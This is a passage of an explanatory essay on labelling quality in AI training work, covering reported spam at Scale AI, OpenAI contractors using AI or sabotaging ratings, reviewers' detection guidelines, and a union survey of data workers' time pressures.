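In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported that internal Scale AI documents described "spammy behavior" by unqualified contributors on projects to train Google's AI models. Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. The documents are good evidence that staff saw a problem, but they don't show how many bad labels Google received.

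More recent accounts concern OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible answers. Having to summarise the request first ought to make people read it, much as Kittur and colleagues' counting questions did, unless a chatbot writes the summary.

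Some contractors evidently did use AI. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

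An internal document tells reviewers of this work not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because "they are not reliable". Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. That is sensible, but honest workers can show each of these signs, since experienced workers are fast and many people overuse dashes. The document also forbids reviewers to tell workers why they suspect AI, since that would help cheats hide it, but this makes it harder for a wrongly accused worker to explain.

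A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either ignored the answers and chose at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Deliberately choosing the worst answer does more harm, since random choices are still right half the time. The contractor doubted that this mattered much, because hundreds of others were rating the same sort of material. That may be right if several people judge each pair, and NVIDIA's filter would discard a lone saboteur's ratings as outliers. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged by only one worker, so nobody would outvote a saboteur there.

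Anonymous accounts like these can show that cheating happens, and the documents show what reviewers are supposed to do about it, but neither shows how common it is. Cox's articles invite contractors to get in touch, and people with a grievance or a good story are more likely to do so. In a workforce of more than ten thousand, "all the time" could mean 1% of people or 30%. The dismissals also don't show how many cheats the reviewers missed, how many honest people they dismissed, or whether anyone removed the suspect labels before training.

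### Too fast and too slow

Workers have their own complaints about quality control. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Many get an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work among workers' problems.

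The union campaigns on these issues and 160 people is a small sample, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But the complaints matter for interpreting a spam filter's results, because a worker who has too little time and doesn't understand the task will produce fast, inconsistent labels, much like those of someone who doesn't care. Removing that worker may improve the current batch, but the next person will get the same instructions and time limit.

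Time targets can also conflict with checks for cheating. If a target is too short, careful workers have to either miss it or work at a speed that looks suspicious. It isn't clear that any one group faces both problems, since the union's respondents and Cox's contractors may work on different projects. A company could time a few trusted people doing the task properly before it sets the target or decides what speed is suspicious. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose sharply while NVIDIA was both removing workers and adding guidance on unclear cases, such as how to rate an answer when the prompt itself is confusing. Nobody separated the two effects, so some of the workers who looked unreliable at the start may only have needed the guidance.
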